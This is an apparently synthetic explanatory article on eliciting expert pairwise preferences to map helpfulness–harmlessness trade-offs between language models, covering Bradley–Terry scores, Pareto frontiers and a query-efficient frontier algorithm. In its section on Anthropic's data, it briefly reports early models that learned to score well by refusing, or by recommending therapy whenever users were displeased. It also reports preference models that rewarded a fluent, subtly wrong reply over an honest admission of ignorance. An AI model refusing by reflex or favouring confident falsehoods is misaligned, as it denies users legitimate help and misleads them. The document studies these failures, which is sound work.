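# Eliciting expert preferences to map trade-offs between properties of language models

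## What is being measured, and the ideas it rests on

In preference elicitation for language models, engineers show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better on a named objective, and infer from the choices what the models are like and what the people want. The usual two objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. The people are called evaluators and are often experts, such as physicians. Each comparison they are asked to make is a query. Their choices between outputs are used to compare configurations, each of which is a model, a prompt, or a model with particular settings.

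In an invented example, a parent writes late at night that a toddler has a fever and asks how much paracetamol to give. One configuration of the model works out a dose in millilitres from the parent's guess at the child's weight. Another gives no figure and tells the parent to ring a pharmacist. The exact dose is more helpful because the parent can act on it immediately, but this also makes it riskier. If the guess is too high or the syrup is double strength, following the answer could cause an overdose.

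Suppose 60 of 100 paediatricians call the first answer better overall. That result is equally consistent with a panel that finds the dose slightly more useful and no more dangerous, and with one that finds it far more useful but rather dangerous and decides that the usefulness outweighs the danger. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know which is true, and collecting more votes on "overall" won't tell them. Real overall rankings can also hide differences in safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness failures in 18.0% of ratings for the model clinicians preferred most and 6.8% for one near the bottom of the ranking, though the models had not faced the same tasks.

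### Scores, frontier and wants

An evaluation may seek three different things, and it is easy to collect data for one and report another.

An elicitation study may estimate each configuration's latent score on each objective, the unobserved value that best explains the evaluators' choices. These scores form a table with one row per configuration.

A study of trade-offs may seek the Pareto frontier, the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on every objective. The frontier shows what the available models can achieve. It doesn't depend on anyone's priorities, beyond the assumption that more of each objective is better.

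Elicitation may instead seek to learn what an evaluator wants. The simplest way to describe this is with a set of weights, which are numbers that sum to one and represent how much each objective counts. A utility function is more general. It can be any rule that turns all of a configuration's scores into one number for how much the evaluator wants it. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course materials, compares choosing a classifier for medical diagnosis, where missing a disease is the more serious error, with choosing one for spam filtering, where losing an email is. Practitioners in the two fields can know every classifier's error rates exactly and still choose differently because they weight the errors differently. These weights have to be inferred from answers to queries about whole configurations, each of which rules out some of the possible weights.

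### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, the statistician Ralph Bradley (1953) described problems with asking tasters for marks out of ten, which would seem simpler than asking them to compare samples. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only a small part of it, and two tasters with the same spread may centre their marks in different places. Bradley quotes two food researchers who called the scale a "rubber yardstick", because a wide gap between two samples would shrink once a third, better sample joined them. He added that when differences are small, a numerical mark can suggest more precision than the judgment has. He also named a drawback of comparison, which is that an order alone doesn't show how large the differences are.

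Scores for two items already show which one the judge rates higher, but a comparison can't be turned back into scores. Comparing is therefore better only if people do it with less noise. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) tested this on a variety of tasks and found that individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons. It also showed theoretically that comparisons give more accurate estimates when their noise is low enough, and that scores do otherwise.

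Later experiments mostly support the same conclusion. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small sample of eight participants worked faster and agreed with one another more when comparing captions than when rating them. The difference in agreement held even after the researchers converted the ratings into implied comparisons to make the test fair. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had more mixed results. When the translations came from the two best systems, annotators who saw them side by side agreed more than those who marked errors in each one separately. For other pairs, the ordering of the methods changed with the language. Bradley would have expected roughly this if the two best systems were also the hardest to tell apart.

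### From choices to latent scores

Repeating a comparison can recover the lost magnitudes. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that an observer shown the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions will not always choose the same one. He treated each specimen as producing an impression that fluctuates around a typical value. The closer the two typical values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse the choice, so the proportion of times the observer picks each specimen measures the distance between the two values. In his simplest case, a specimen picked 76% of the time is about one standard deviation of a single impression above the other. Thurstone's first requirement was that the experimenter specify which attribute the observer should judge.

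Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952, for sensory testing of food. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledges that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the same model first, in 1929, for chess tournaments. It replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a logistic one, and in practice the two give very similar results. Write sᵢ and sⱼ for the latent scores of configurations i and j on one objective. Then

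P(evaluator prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If i has a helpfulness score of 1 and j a score of 0, the chance that i is preferred is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Solving the same formula for the gap gives ln(60/40), or about 0.41, for the 60 paediatricians in 100.

The formula uses only differences, so the zero point of each objective is arbitrary. A gap measures how reliably evaluators choose one side, which may not match how much is at stake. If every pharmacist notices the same trivial omission, the gap on that objective will be large.

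An iterative procedure fits the scores by giving every item a positive "worth", whose logarithm is its latent score, and starting all the worths equal. In each round, it divides each item's total wins by a sum over its opponents, in which each opponent contributes the number of comparisons between the two items divided by the sum of their current worths. It then rescales the results to add up to one, and repeats until they settle. Bradley works through a taste test of four product variants, T1 to T4, in which T1 won 66 of its 251 comparisons (140 against T2, 54 against T3 and 57 against T4). With all worths at 0.25, every pair sums to 0.5, so T1's new value is 66 / (251 / 0.5), about 0.131, or 0.137 after rescaling. About ten rounds usually suffice, and the worths of T1 to T4 settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143.

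Nobody in that test compared T3 with T4, but both were compared with T1 and T2, so the fitted worths still give T3 a 62% chance of beating T4. This works only if the comparisons connect every item to all the others, directly or through other items. An item that wins every comparison has no finite latent score.

Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his food data well. When it did not, one or more items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and tasters may have been responding to it. A bad fit can be a sign that one score combines two objectives. Pooling evaluators' choices can also mislead. In an example from the 1952 paper, one judge of roast pork chose meat from the first of three diets in one of ten comparisons, another chose it in seven of ten, and their combined votes made the diets look much alike.

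### Two objectives, two sets of comparisons

The formula passed into language model training with little change. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added a deliberate split between helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the AI company Anthropic, they had crowdworkers converse with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly left the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They gathered about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

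They then trained preference models, networks that predict which reply people will choose. A preference model trained on only one of the two sets did significantly worse than chance on the other. This is strong evidence of conflict between the two objectives, since a model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored 50%. It is weaker evidence about any particular reply, because the two sets came from different conversations and the design does not show how evaluators would have judged the same pair of replies on both objectives.

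Asking workers to choose the more harmful reply also produced data with examples of what to avoid but hardly any of good answers to dangerous requests. The model could score well just by refusing. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

Honesty had no set of its own and was only part of the helpfulness instruction. In one test pair, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search; the other reply is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The preference models scored the second much higher. Researchers wrote both replies by hand, so the pair was unlike the training data, but the result shows that when one question covers two objectives, one of them can be neglected.

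Because the sets were kept apart, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) could later train its starting models on human helpfulness comparisons alone and use AI feedback to train for harmlessness.

### Four configurations

The discussion from here on uses a small example with four configurations, A, B, M and C. The first two columns below give their latent scores. The remaining columns show the results of three scalarizations, which are formulas that combine several objectives into one number for a search to maximize (or, in the last column, minimize). All three use equal weights of 0.5.

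| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum | Smallest weighted score | Largest weighted shortfall from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

C is off the frontier because each of the others beats it on both objectives. A is on the frontier because it is the most helpful, and B because it is the most harmless. M is also on it because it is more harmless than A and more helpful than B.

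This is the strict version of the frontier, which Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) use to rank language models in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*. Under the more common definition, one configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The two definitions differ only when configurations tie on a property. A fifth configuration at (1, −0.5) would be on the strict frontier but not the common one, because A ties with it on helpfulness and beats it on the other property. Shan and colleagues defend keeping such a configuration because a user who cares only about helpfulness has no performance reason to reject it.

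If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is w for A, 1 − w for B, and 0.45 for M whatever w is. The larger of w and 1 − w is at least 0.5, so either A or B always beats M, and no weighted sum ranks M first. On a plot, M lies just below the straight line from A to B, where the frontier bends inward. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) states the general limit that weighted sums find only the convex part of a frontier. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises the same problem for aligning language models. It also raises a second problem, that opposite models can get the same score, as A and B do in the table when they tie at 0.5 with equal weights.

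Splitting users evenly between A and B gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), better than M on both properties, which is one argument for rejecting M. But each user would still get either the risky model or the unhelpful one, and a hospital may reasonably want neither. If an evaluator prefers M to both, a weighted sum is the wrong utility function for that person, because preferring M to A requires w below 0.45 and preferring M to B requires w above 0.55.

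The Chebyshev rule (also spelled Tchebycheff) can represent such a preference. In its simplest form, it picks the option whose smallest weighted score is highest. With equal weights, M comes first with 0.225, while A and B each score zero. This form needs care with Bradley–Terry scores because their zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every harmlessness score changes no predicted choice, but it moves A to first place.

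The more usual form avoids this. *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models* (2026) defines it as choosing the configuration whose largest weighted deviation from an ideal point is smallest. Here the ideal point is (1, 1), the best score available on each objective. Shifting an objective's zero moves the ideal point along with the scores, so the ranking doesn't change. M comes first when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.35 and 0.65, A comes first above that range, and B below it, so changing the weights can select every configuration on the frontier. However, taking a maximum puts a kink in the function, which slows gradient-based training.

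How much this matters depends on the frontier. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches over the software around a language model agent, used the Chebyshev form and found narrow frontiers on its benchmarks. In the last round of one search, a single candidate was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule would find it.

It also depends on small differences in scores. If M had scored (0.55, 0.55), a weighted sum would have ranked it first at equal weights. A's chance of beating M on helpfulness would then be 61.1% instead of 63.4%, and separating those two figures by two standard errors would take roughly 1,700 queries on that one pair. Experts rarely have time for that many, so the choice of queries matters as much as the formulas.

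The first step is to word the question, which determines what a latent score measures. The next is to find the frontier. Anyone who wants more of both objectives can rule out configuration C without saying how they would trade one for the other, so evaluators have fewer queries to answer. Evaluators then answer queries that reveal their preferences among the remaining configurations. The last step is to check whether their answers are reliable, which requires the study to include repeated queries from the start.

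## Deciding what to ask the evaluators

The designer of a study must decide whether to ask evaluators one overall question or one per objective, whether to force a choice or allow ties, whether to ask how strong a preference is as well as which option is preferred, and whether to collect ratings as well as comparisons.

### What an overall answer mixes together

Suppose that evaluators who make an overall choice combine the two objectives in a weighted sum, with weight w on helpfulness. The gap they perceive between two configurations is then

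overall gap = w × helpfulness gap + (1 − w) × harmlessness gap

Since 60% of the paediatricians preferred the exact dose, the overall gap on the left side of the equation is about 0.41. On the right side, w, the helpfulness gap and the harmlessness gap are still unknown. If w is 0.5, the overall gap could come from a helpfulness gap of 0.82 and no harmlessness gap, or from a helpfulness gap of 2.82 and a harmlessness gap of −2. Asking the panel about helpfulness and harmlessness separately would distinguish the two cases. In the first, 69% would call the exact dose more helpful and 50% would call it more harmless. In the second, 94% would call it more helpful and 12% would call it more harmless.

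An overall answer constrains the weights only loosely, even when the scores are known. In the four-configuration example, if an evaluator prefers A to M, we learn only that w exceeds 0.45. Someone who cares slightly more about harmlessness than helpfulness (w = 0.46) would give the same answer as someone who ignores harmlessness altogether (w = 1).

An overall preference can also be unrelated to the objective a study is meant to measure. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had a trained team compare 2,205 pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, allowing ties on each. The team judged 94.6% of the pairs tied on safety and 72.4% tied on truthfulness, but only 13.8% tied overall. In 10.2% of pairs, each response won on at least one criterion.

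The safety figure is partly due to the material, because the guidelines excluded refusals and examples that needed much expertise. Even so, at that rate, about five in 100 harmlessness queries would produce a preference for either side. A study of trade-offs therefore needs prompts like the parent's question about paracetamol, where a more useful answer can also be a riskier one.

### Do clinicians' overall choices track safety?

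Elhassan and colleagues tested this on MOOVE, a platform where clinicians see two answers to a clinical prompt without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians choose the better answer and rate both from −2 to +2 on several criteria. A rating of −1 means the answer could mislead or omits a key constraint, and −2 means it is dangerous or materially misleading. The data cover 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by over 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries.

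For 5,168 of these comparisons the researchers had full ratings, so they could check whether the answer a clinician chose was also the one that clinician had rated safer. They reported how often the chosen answer had the lower rating, and how often it had a rating no higher than the rejected answer's. For harmlessness these shares were 4.0% and 46.0%. Subtracting one from the other separates the ties:

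| Criterion | Chosen answer rated lower | Rated equal | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Managing uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria.

The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but the table only partly supports this. When clinicians rated one answer more harmless than the other, they chose it 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). For accuracy, the figure is 97%. These figures may be somewhat inflated, because the same clinician made the choice and gave the ratings, and one could have influenced the other.

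Most of the 46.0% consists of ties, which have two possible explanations. The answers may have been equally harmless, so that choosing the clearer one was sensible, or the five-point scale may have been too coarse to register a real difference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker Nvidia collected both five-point helpfulness ratings and comparisons of the same responses. When two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But Mikhailov's annotators compared safety directly and still called most pairs tied. Nobody asked the clinicians directly which answer was less harmful, so their data can't settle which explanation is right.

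The study also used logistic regression to try to predict the clinicians' choices from differences between the two answers. It measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a model that always gives each answer a 50% chance. A value of 0 means the differences predict choices no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect prediction.

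Harmlessness and accuracy ratings alone gave 0.551, while length together with ratings of clarity and completeness gave 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek further care contributed almost nothing (0.0002). All the features together gave 0.731. These scores correspond to a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the answer the clinician chose of 73% using harmlessness and accuracy, 75% using length, clarity and completeness, and 83% using all the features.

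Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" features and conclude that they outweigh safety. But the difference is small, and they give no margin of error. The groups also overlap heavily, since their separate values add up to far more than 0.731. Adding the other features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.180, while adding the safety ratings to the other features raises it by at most 0.143. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature in medicine, since an answer that leaves out the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is both incomplete and unsafe. The regression shows that clinicians reward more than safety, as we would expect when they are asked about overall quality.

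### The printed correlation

The paper's claim about whole models rests on weaker evidence. One figure plots preference against the harmlessness failure rate (the share of ratings at −1 or below) and shows a Pearson correlation of −0.61 and a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64. But both correlations are about −0.06 when recomputed from the preference scores and failure rates of the 12 models in the main results table. The absence of a thirteenth model can't explain the discrepancy, because adding it could not bring the rank correlation below about −0.26, whatever its scores.

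The minus sign in −0.61 is also ambiguous. If the calculation used preference scores, it would mean that better-liked models failed less often, which would undercut the paper's argument. If the calculation used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, it would mean that they failed more often. The table shows neither pattern. The most preferred model had the highest failure rate, at 18.0%, but the third most preferred had the lowest, at 5.0%.

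A correlation near zero gives no reason to use a preference ranking as a safety ranking. But twelve models are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

The models also received different tasks. Some had to interpret electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of responses failed on harmlessness or accuracy, while others received no images. A second table reports harmlessness failure rates of 22.0% on short prompts and 36.9% on long ones, but no model in the main table exceeds 18.0%, so the two tables probably draw on different sets of ratings. None of this affects the results for individual comparisons, which are better evidence because both answers respond to the same prompt.

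Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. They reverse a clinician's recorded choice whenever the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. Several models changed places in the ranking. The rule would reverse at most 6.1% of choices in the fully rated comparisons, but neighbouring models can be so close that a few reversals reorder them. For example, two neighbouring models had preference scores of 0.02 and 0.01.

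Under this rule, a one-point advantage on harmlessness overrides any amount of helpfulness, so the researchers' priorities replace the clinicians' own. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar priority to separate labels for helpfulness and safety. It ranks helpful and safe responses first, then unhelpful but safe ones, then harmful and unhelpful ones, and finally those that are helpful in doing harm. Anyone who disagrees with that order can apply a different one to the same labels, which wouldn't be possible with a single overall vote.

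### Length and formatting

Clinicians on MOOVE tended to prefer longer answers, even though long answers failed on harmlessness more often (49.7% against 22.6% for short ones). Harder prompts may need longer answers, so length itself may not cause the higher failure rate.

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks at style more closely. Clinicians entered their own medical questions and compared answers from two models, choosing one answer, "tie" or "neither". They gave reasons for 153 of the 1,571 preferences collected, citing depth and detail in about a third of these and accuracy in about a fifth. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the rest.

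To find out whether style was driving the ranking, they added it to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of preferring i to j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

Each β estimates how much a feature shifts the choice between two models with equal latent scores. The coefficient for length was statistically indistinguishable from zero once the other features were included. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. Formatting did not determine most of the ranking, since the models' scores with and without these adjustments had a correlation of 0.96, although the order at the top changed.

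This adjustment can't detect an answer that is plainly formatted, persuasive and wrong, a risk that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Removing style isn't always right either. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators comparing code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established conventions, because readable code is more useful. A parent reading about a fever at midnight may also need a clear layout. The study's designers should decide beforehand whether presentation counts towards helpfulness, and tell the evaluators.

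### Ties and strength

The argument for forcing a choice is that evaluators can use a tie to avoid a difficult judgement. For their 2024 data, Wang and colleagues removed the tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair, and in 22% of cases their answers averaged about zero, meaning no overall preference. The researchers excluded those pairs from training. Instead of ties, the close pairs had produced disagreement between annotators, which a study with one evaluator per pair would have missed.

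When evaluators must choose between similar outputs, irrelevant factors are also more likely to affect the choice. In the same data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and the gap was especially large when they rated one response "slightly better". The order may not have caused this, since stronger models may have appeared second more often. Randomizing the order prevents either problem from favouring one configuration.

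When a study allows ties, the analyst has to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 evaluators compare i with j, and 30 choose i, 20 choose j and 50 call a tie. Dropping the ties gives i a 60% win rate and a gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives i a 55% win rate and a gap of 0.20.

Whether to discard ties depends on what a tie means, and the evidence conflicts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were more common between closely matched models, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the margin of preference. Discarding ties therefore makes models look easier to separate than they are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined votes from public chatbot comparisons, 30–40% of which were ties, and found almost no link between ties and how close the two models' ratings were. Ties were more common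 on very easy or highly objective questions, and ignoring them when updating the ratings usually improved predictions of later votes, by a relative 1–3% or so. For expert studies with few queries, it seems safest to record ties and report the scores with and without them.

Asking how much better the chosen output is should provide more information per query, but people use the labels differently, which is Bradley's "rubber yardstick" problem. In the 2025 Nvidia data, annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another hedged more. The second group may have had easier prompts, or the vendors may have trained their staff differently.

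Asking annotators how strong their preferences are has helped training modestly. When Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more influence in training a preference model, its benchmark score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. When they instead required a larger gap between the scores for stronger preferences, the benchmark score stayed at 91.5. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) gained 3.0 points by using the level of agreement among four annotators, but only a statistically insignificant 0.6 points by using annotators' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear". Inferring the size of a difference from how often people choose each side, as Thurstone did, thus worked better than asking them to state it.

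Strength labels can still help identify doubtful answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants saw the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side more often when they had first said "much better" than when they had said "slightly better".

### Adding ratings

Comparisons are seriously limited for assessing safety because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. A configuration can win every harmlessness query and still be dangerous if the alternatives are worse. Ratings with defined levels, such as MOOVE's, can show how often a model fails outright. Letting evaluators answer "neither" gives some of the same protection with less effort.

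However, ratings are a poor substitute for comparisons. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) separately collected ratings from 1 to 7 and comparisons of the same responses. When they converted the ratings into implied choices, these disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Some disagreements were ties in one format but not the other, and the inconsistent pairs tended to be close in quality. Annotators also seemed to favour denser responses when rating and more accurate ones when comparing.

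The evaluation format affected which training method looked better. When people compared outputs, the system built on comparison data had an 11.2% advantage over the base model, and the one built on ratings had a 5.3% advantage. When people rated the outputs instead, the advantages were 4% and 5%, respectively.

Wang and colleagues found much closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings. Their annotators rated both responses immediately before comparing them, which probably made their ratings and preferences more consistent. Researchers who want to use ratings as an independent check on preferences should collect the two separately, but collecting them together is fine if the ratings are only needed for failure rates.

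Direct comparison also produces fewer ties. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), 8.5% of direct comparisons were ties, compared with 19.5% of those inferred from separate scores.

### What evaluators think the words mean

Separate questions help only if evaluators understand them the same way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the example of the feverish toddler, the first might prefer the answer that gives the dose, the second an answer that starts by reassuring the parent, and the third one that tells the parent to ring a pharmacist. Each annotator could answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret it differently.

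Mikhailov and colleagues defined naturalness as being more "human-like", and annotators judged 2.5% of Hindi pairs tied on it but 95.1% of French pairs. The two groups may have understood the criterion differently, so comparing their scores is risky. The figures don't prove a difference in understanding, because the models may have differed more in Hindi and each language had only a small group of annotators.

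The simplest precaution is to replace the label with a description of the answer's consequence. For example, "Which answer is more harmless?" could become "If the parent follows each answer exactly, which is less likely to hurt the child?", and "Which is more helpful?" could become "Which answer better enables the parent to decide what to do now?" A pilot in which evaluators explain their choices would show whether they understood the questions. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest statistical tests for whether a question works differently in different groups, but these need more data than a small expert panel usually provides.

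### Choosing a design

A single question about overall preference suits a buyer who needs to choose one model for users and prompts like those in the study, and who doesn't need to know why experts preferred it. The question is quick to answer and lets experts consider qualities that nobody thought to list. The answers can't be used to place models on a frontier, because that requires a score on each objective.

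Questions about each objective provide those scores, and evaluators may answer them more consistently. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement between crowdworkers on a single question, compared with 69.00% on a separate question about helpfulness and 66.53% on one about safety.

They also take longer. Mikhailov and colleagues report an average of 12 minutes per pair for five judgments with written reasons. Clinicians on MedArena took an average of 2.5 minutes, and a median of 55 seconds, to make one overall choice. At the average rates, the 1,700 or so queries needed to separate the two close win rates in the earlier example would take 340 hours with five judgments and written reasons, or 71 hours with one overall choice. Much of the difference probably comes from writing reasons and checking facts, so a study could ask for reasons on only a sample of pairs.

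Asking an evaluator about both objectives on the same pair of outputs saves time because they read the outputs only once, but the first answer may influence the second. Using separate groups of evaluators, as Anthropic did for its helpfulness and harmlessness data, avoids this but doubles the reading.

The best way to start mapping trade-offs is to ask evaluators one question per objective, allowing ties and randomizing the order of the outputs. If an objective concerns safety, evaluators should also rate the outputs on a scale with a defined level for failure. Once the scores are known, it becomes useful again to ask which output is better overall, because evaluators reveal a preference between helpfulness and harmlessness only when they choose between outputs that differ on both.

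## Finding the best trade-offs among a fixed set of models

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of K configurations are on the frontier for d objectives. Some configurations are so much worse than another that relatively few expert answers rule them out, while close cases take thousands. Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE), the algorithm that Shan and colleagues propose, settles the clear cases early and uses the remaining queries on the close ones, rather than putting the same number of queries to the experts about every pair on every objective. It stops when the chance of a wrong frontier is no more than a level δ that the user sets beforehand, typically 5%.

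### Win rates against random opponents

VB-EGE doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Instead, it estimates a Borda score for each configuration on each objective, which is the chance that an evaluator prefers that configuration to an opponent picked at random from the others:

b(i, r) = the average, over the other K − 1 configurations j, of P(evaluator prefers i to j on objective r)

To estimate the probability that a configuration beats a random opponent on a given objective, the algorithm draws an opponent at random, asks an evaluator which of the two is better on that objective, and records a win or a loss. The estimate is the proportion of wins over repeated comparisons. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) describes how this turns a comparison problem into a standard bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses an option and observes a noisy score for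 it.

The frontier depends only on how the configurations rank on each objective. Borda scores give the same ranking as latent scores, so they can be used instead. If i has a higher latent score than j, then i beats any third configuration more often than j does, because the chance of winning always rises with the difference in scores. i also beats j more than half the time. The Borda score averages these win rates, so it is higher for i than for j.

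In the four-configuration example, M has a higher latent score than B on helpfulness. M wins 37% of comparisons against A, 81% against C and 61% against B, for an average of 59.6%. B wins 27% against A, 73% against C and 39% against M, for an average of 46.3%.

This argument works with any rising curve, not just the Bradley–Terry curve, but it fails if preferences are circular. In web-search data from Microsoft, Jamieson and colleagues found no item that beat every other item more than half the time. Borda scores can still be calculated for such data, but they measure how an item does against the particular items it is compared with. In an extreme example from the same paper, one item beats every rival 51% of the time, but a second item has a much higher Borda score because it loses only narrowly to the first and beats all the others every time.

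Borda scores preserve the order of latent scores but not the distances between them, so they shouldn't replace latent scores in a weighted sum. VB-EGE also doesn't use the identity of the opponent it draws for each comparison. A study should record the opponents anyway, so that researchers can fit latent scores to the same answers later.

### Measuring how clear each case is

After each batch of queries, the algorithm calculates a gap for every configuration, which measures how clearly it is on or off the frontier. The calculation uses two quantities:

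margin(j over i) = the smallest value of b(j, r) − b(i, r) on any objective

lead(i over j) = the largest value of b(i, r) − b(j, r) on any objective

The margin is positive only if j is ahead of i on every objective, meaning j dominates i. The lead is positive if i is ahead of j on at least one objective.

If some other configuration dominates i, the gap for i is the largest margin that any configuration has over it. If nothing dominates i, the algorithm considers each rival j and takes the smaller of two numbers:

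- lead(i over j), which is how far i is from being dominated by j
- lead(j over i), or zero if that is negative, plus the largest margin that any configuration has over j, or zero if nothing dominates j

The gap for i is the smallest result across all the rivals. The second number keeps the algorithm from setting i aside while the status of j is in doubt, since i may be the best evidence against j. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, built the original elimination method around these gaps, for problems where each sample directly gives a score on every objective.

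The full procedure is:

1. Make every configuration active.
2. In phase m, put queries about each active configuration until it has n = 2 × 4ᵐ × ln(4Kdm²/δ) results on each objective, rounded up. Draw its opponents from all the other original configurations, including those already settled.
3. Compute the Borda scores of the active configurations and their gaps relative to one another.
4. If the largest gap exceeds 4 × √(ln(4Kdm²/δ) / 2n), which is about 2/2ᵐ, settle that configuration. Reject it if another active configuration dominates it, and otherwise accept it as part of the frontier. If there is a tie for the largest gap, settle a dominated configuration first.
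5. Remove the settled configuration from the active set and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same answers until no gap exceeds the threshold. Then begin the next phase.
6. When only one active configuration remains, accept it and stop.

The algorithm keeps settled configurations available as opponents because removing them would change what a Borda score measures. If it removed C, M's true helpfulness score would fall from 0.596 to 0.488, and the algorithm could no longer combine old answers with new ones.

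The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed proportion is likely to be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated Borda score in every phase differs from its true value by at most a quarter of the threshold. The estimated difference between two scores is then wrong by at most half the threshold, which is too little to make a configuration that isn't dominated look dominated by more than the threshold. Each phase halves the threshold, which requires about four times as many answers.

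### The four configurations

The true Borda scores and gaps in the example are:

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.749 | 0.463 | 0.132 |
| B | 0.463 | 0.749 | 0.132 |
| M | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.132 |
| C | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.403 |

M leads C by 0.403 on both objectives. A leads C by 0.556 on helpfulness but only 0.270 on harmlessness, so its margin, the smaller of the two leads, is 0.270. B leads C by 0.270 on helpfulness and 0.556 on harmlessness, so it has the same margin as A. M, which no weighted sum ranks first, therefore provides the strongest evidence against C.

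The other three gaps come from M's narrow leads over A on harmlessness and over B on helpfulness, both 0.132 before rounding. Without M's lead on harmlessness, A would dominate M, so the gap is 0.132 for A as well as for M, even though A leads M by 0.153 on helpfulness.

With δ at 5%, and assuming that the estimates match the true scores, VB-EGE would proceed as follows:

| Phase | Results per configuration and objective | Threshold | Settled | Total queries |
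|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 1.00 | none | 416 |
| 2 | 252 | 0.50 | none | 2,016 |
| 3 | 1,109 | 0.25 | C rejected | 8,872 |
| 4 | 4,728 | 0.125 | A, B and M accepted | 30,586 |

In practice the estimates vary, and 0.132 is just above the last threshold. By a normal approximation, about 59% of runs would finish in phase 4. Most of the rest would need a fifth phase and about 91,000 queries in total.

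Even 30,586 queries would take nearly 1,300 hours at MedArena's average of 2.5 minutes per comparison. VB-EGE needs the same number of answers on each objective, so evaluators who answered both questions about each pair would read about 15,300 pairs.

Rejecting C early saves only 19% of the 37,824 queries that the same schedule would take without elimination. Elimination saves much more when there are many configurations and most are easy to reject.

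### What the guarantee promises

If every gap is positive, then with probability at least 1 − δ VB-EGE returns exactly the right frontier and uses no more than this many queries:

dK + 128d × Σᵢ (Lᵢ / gᵢ²)

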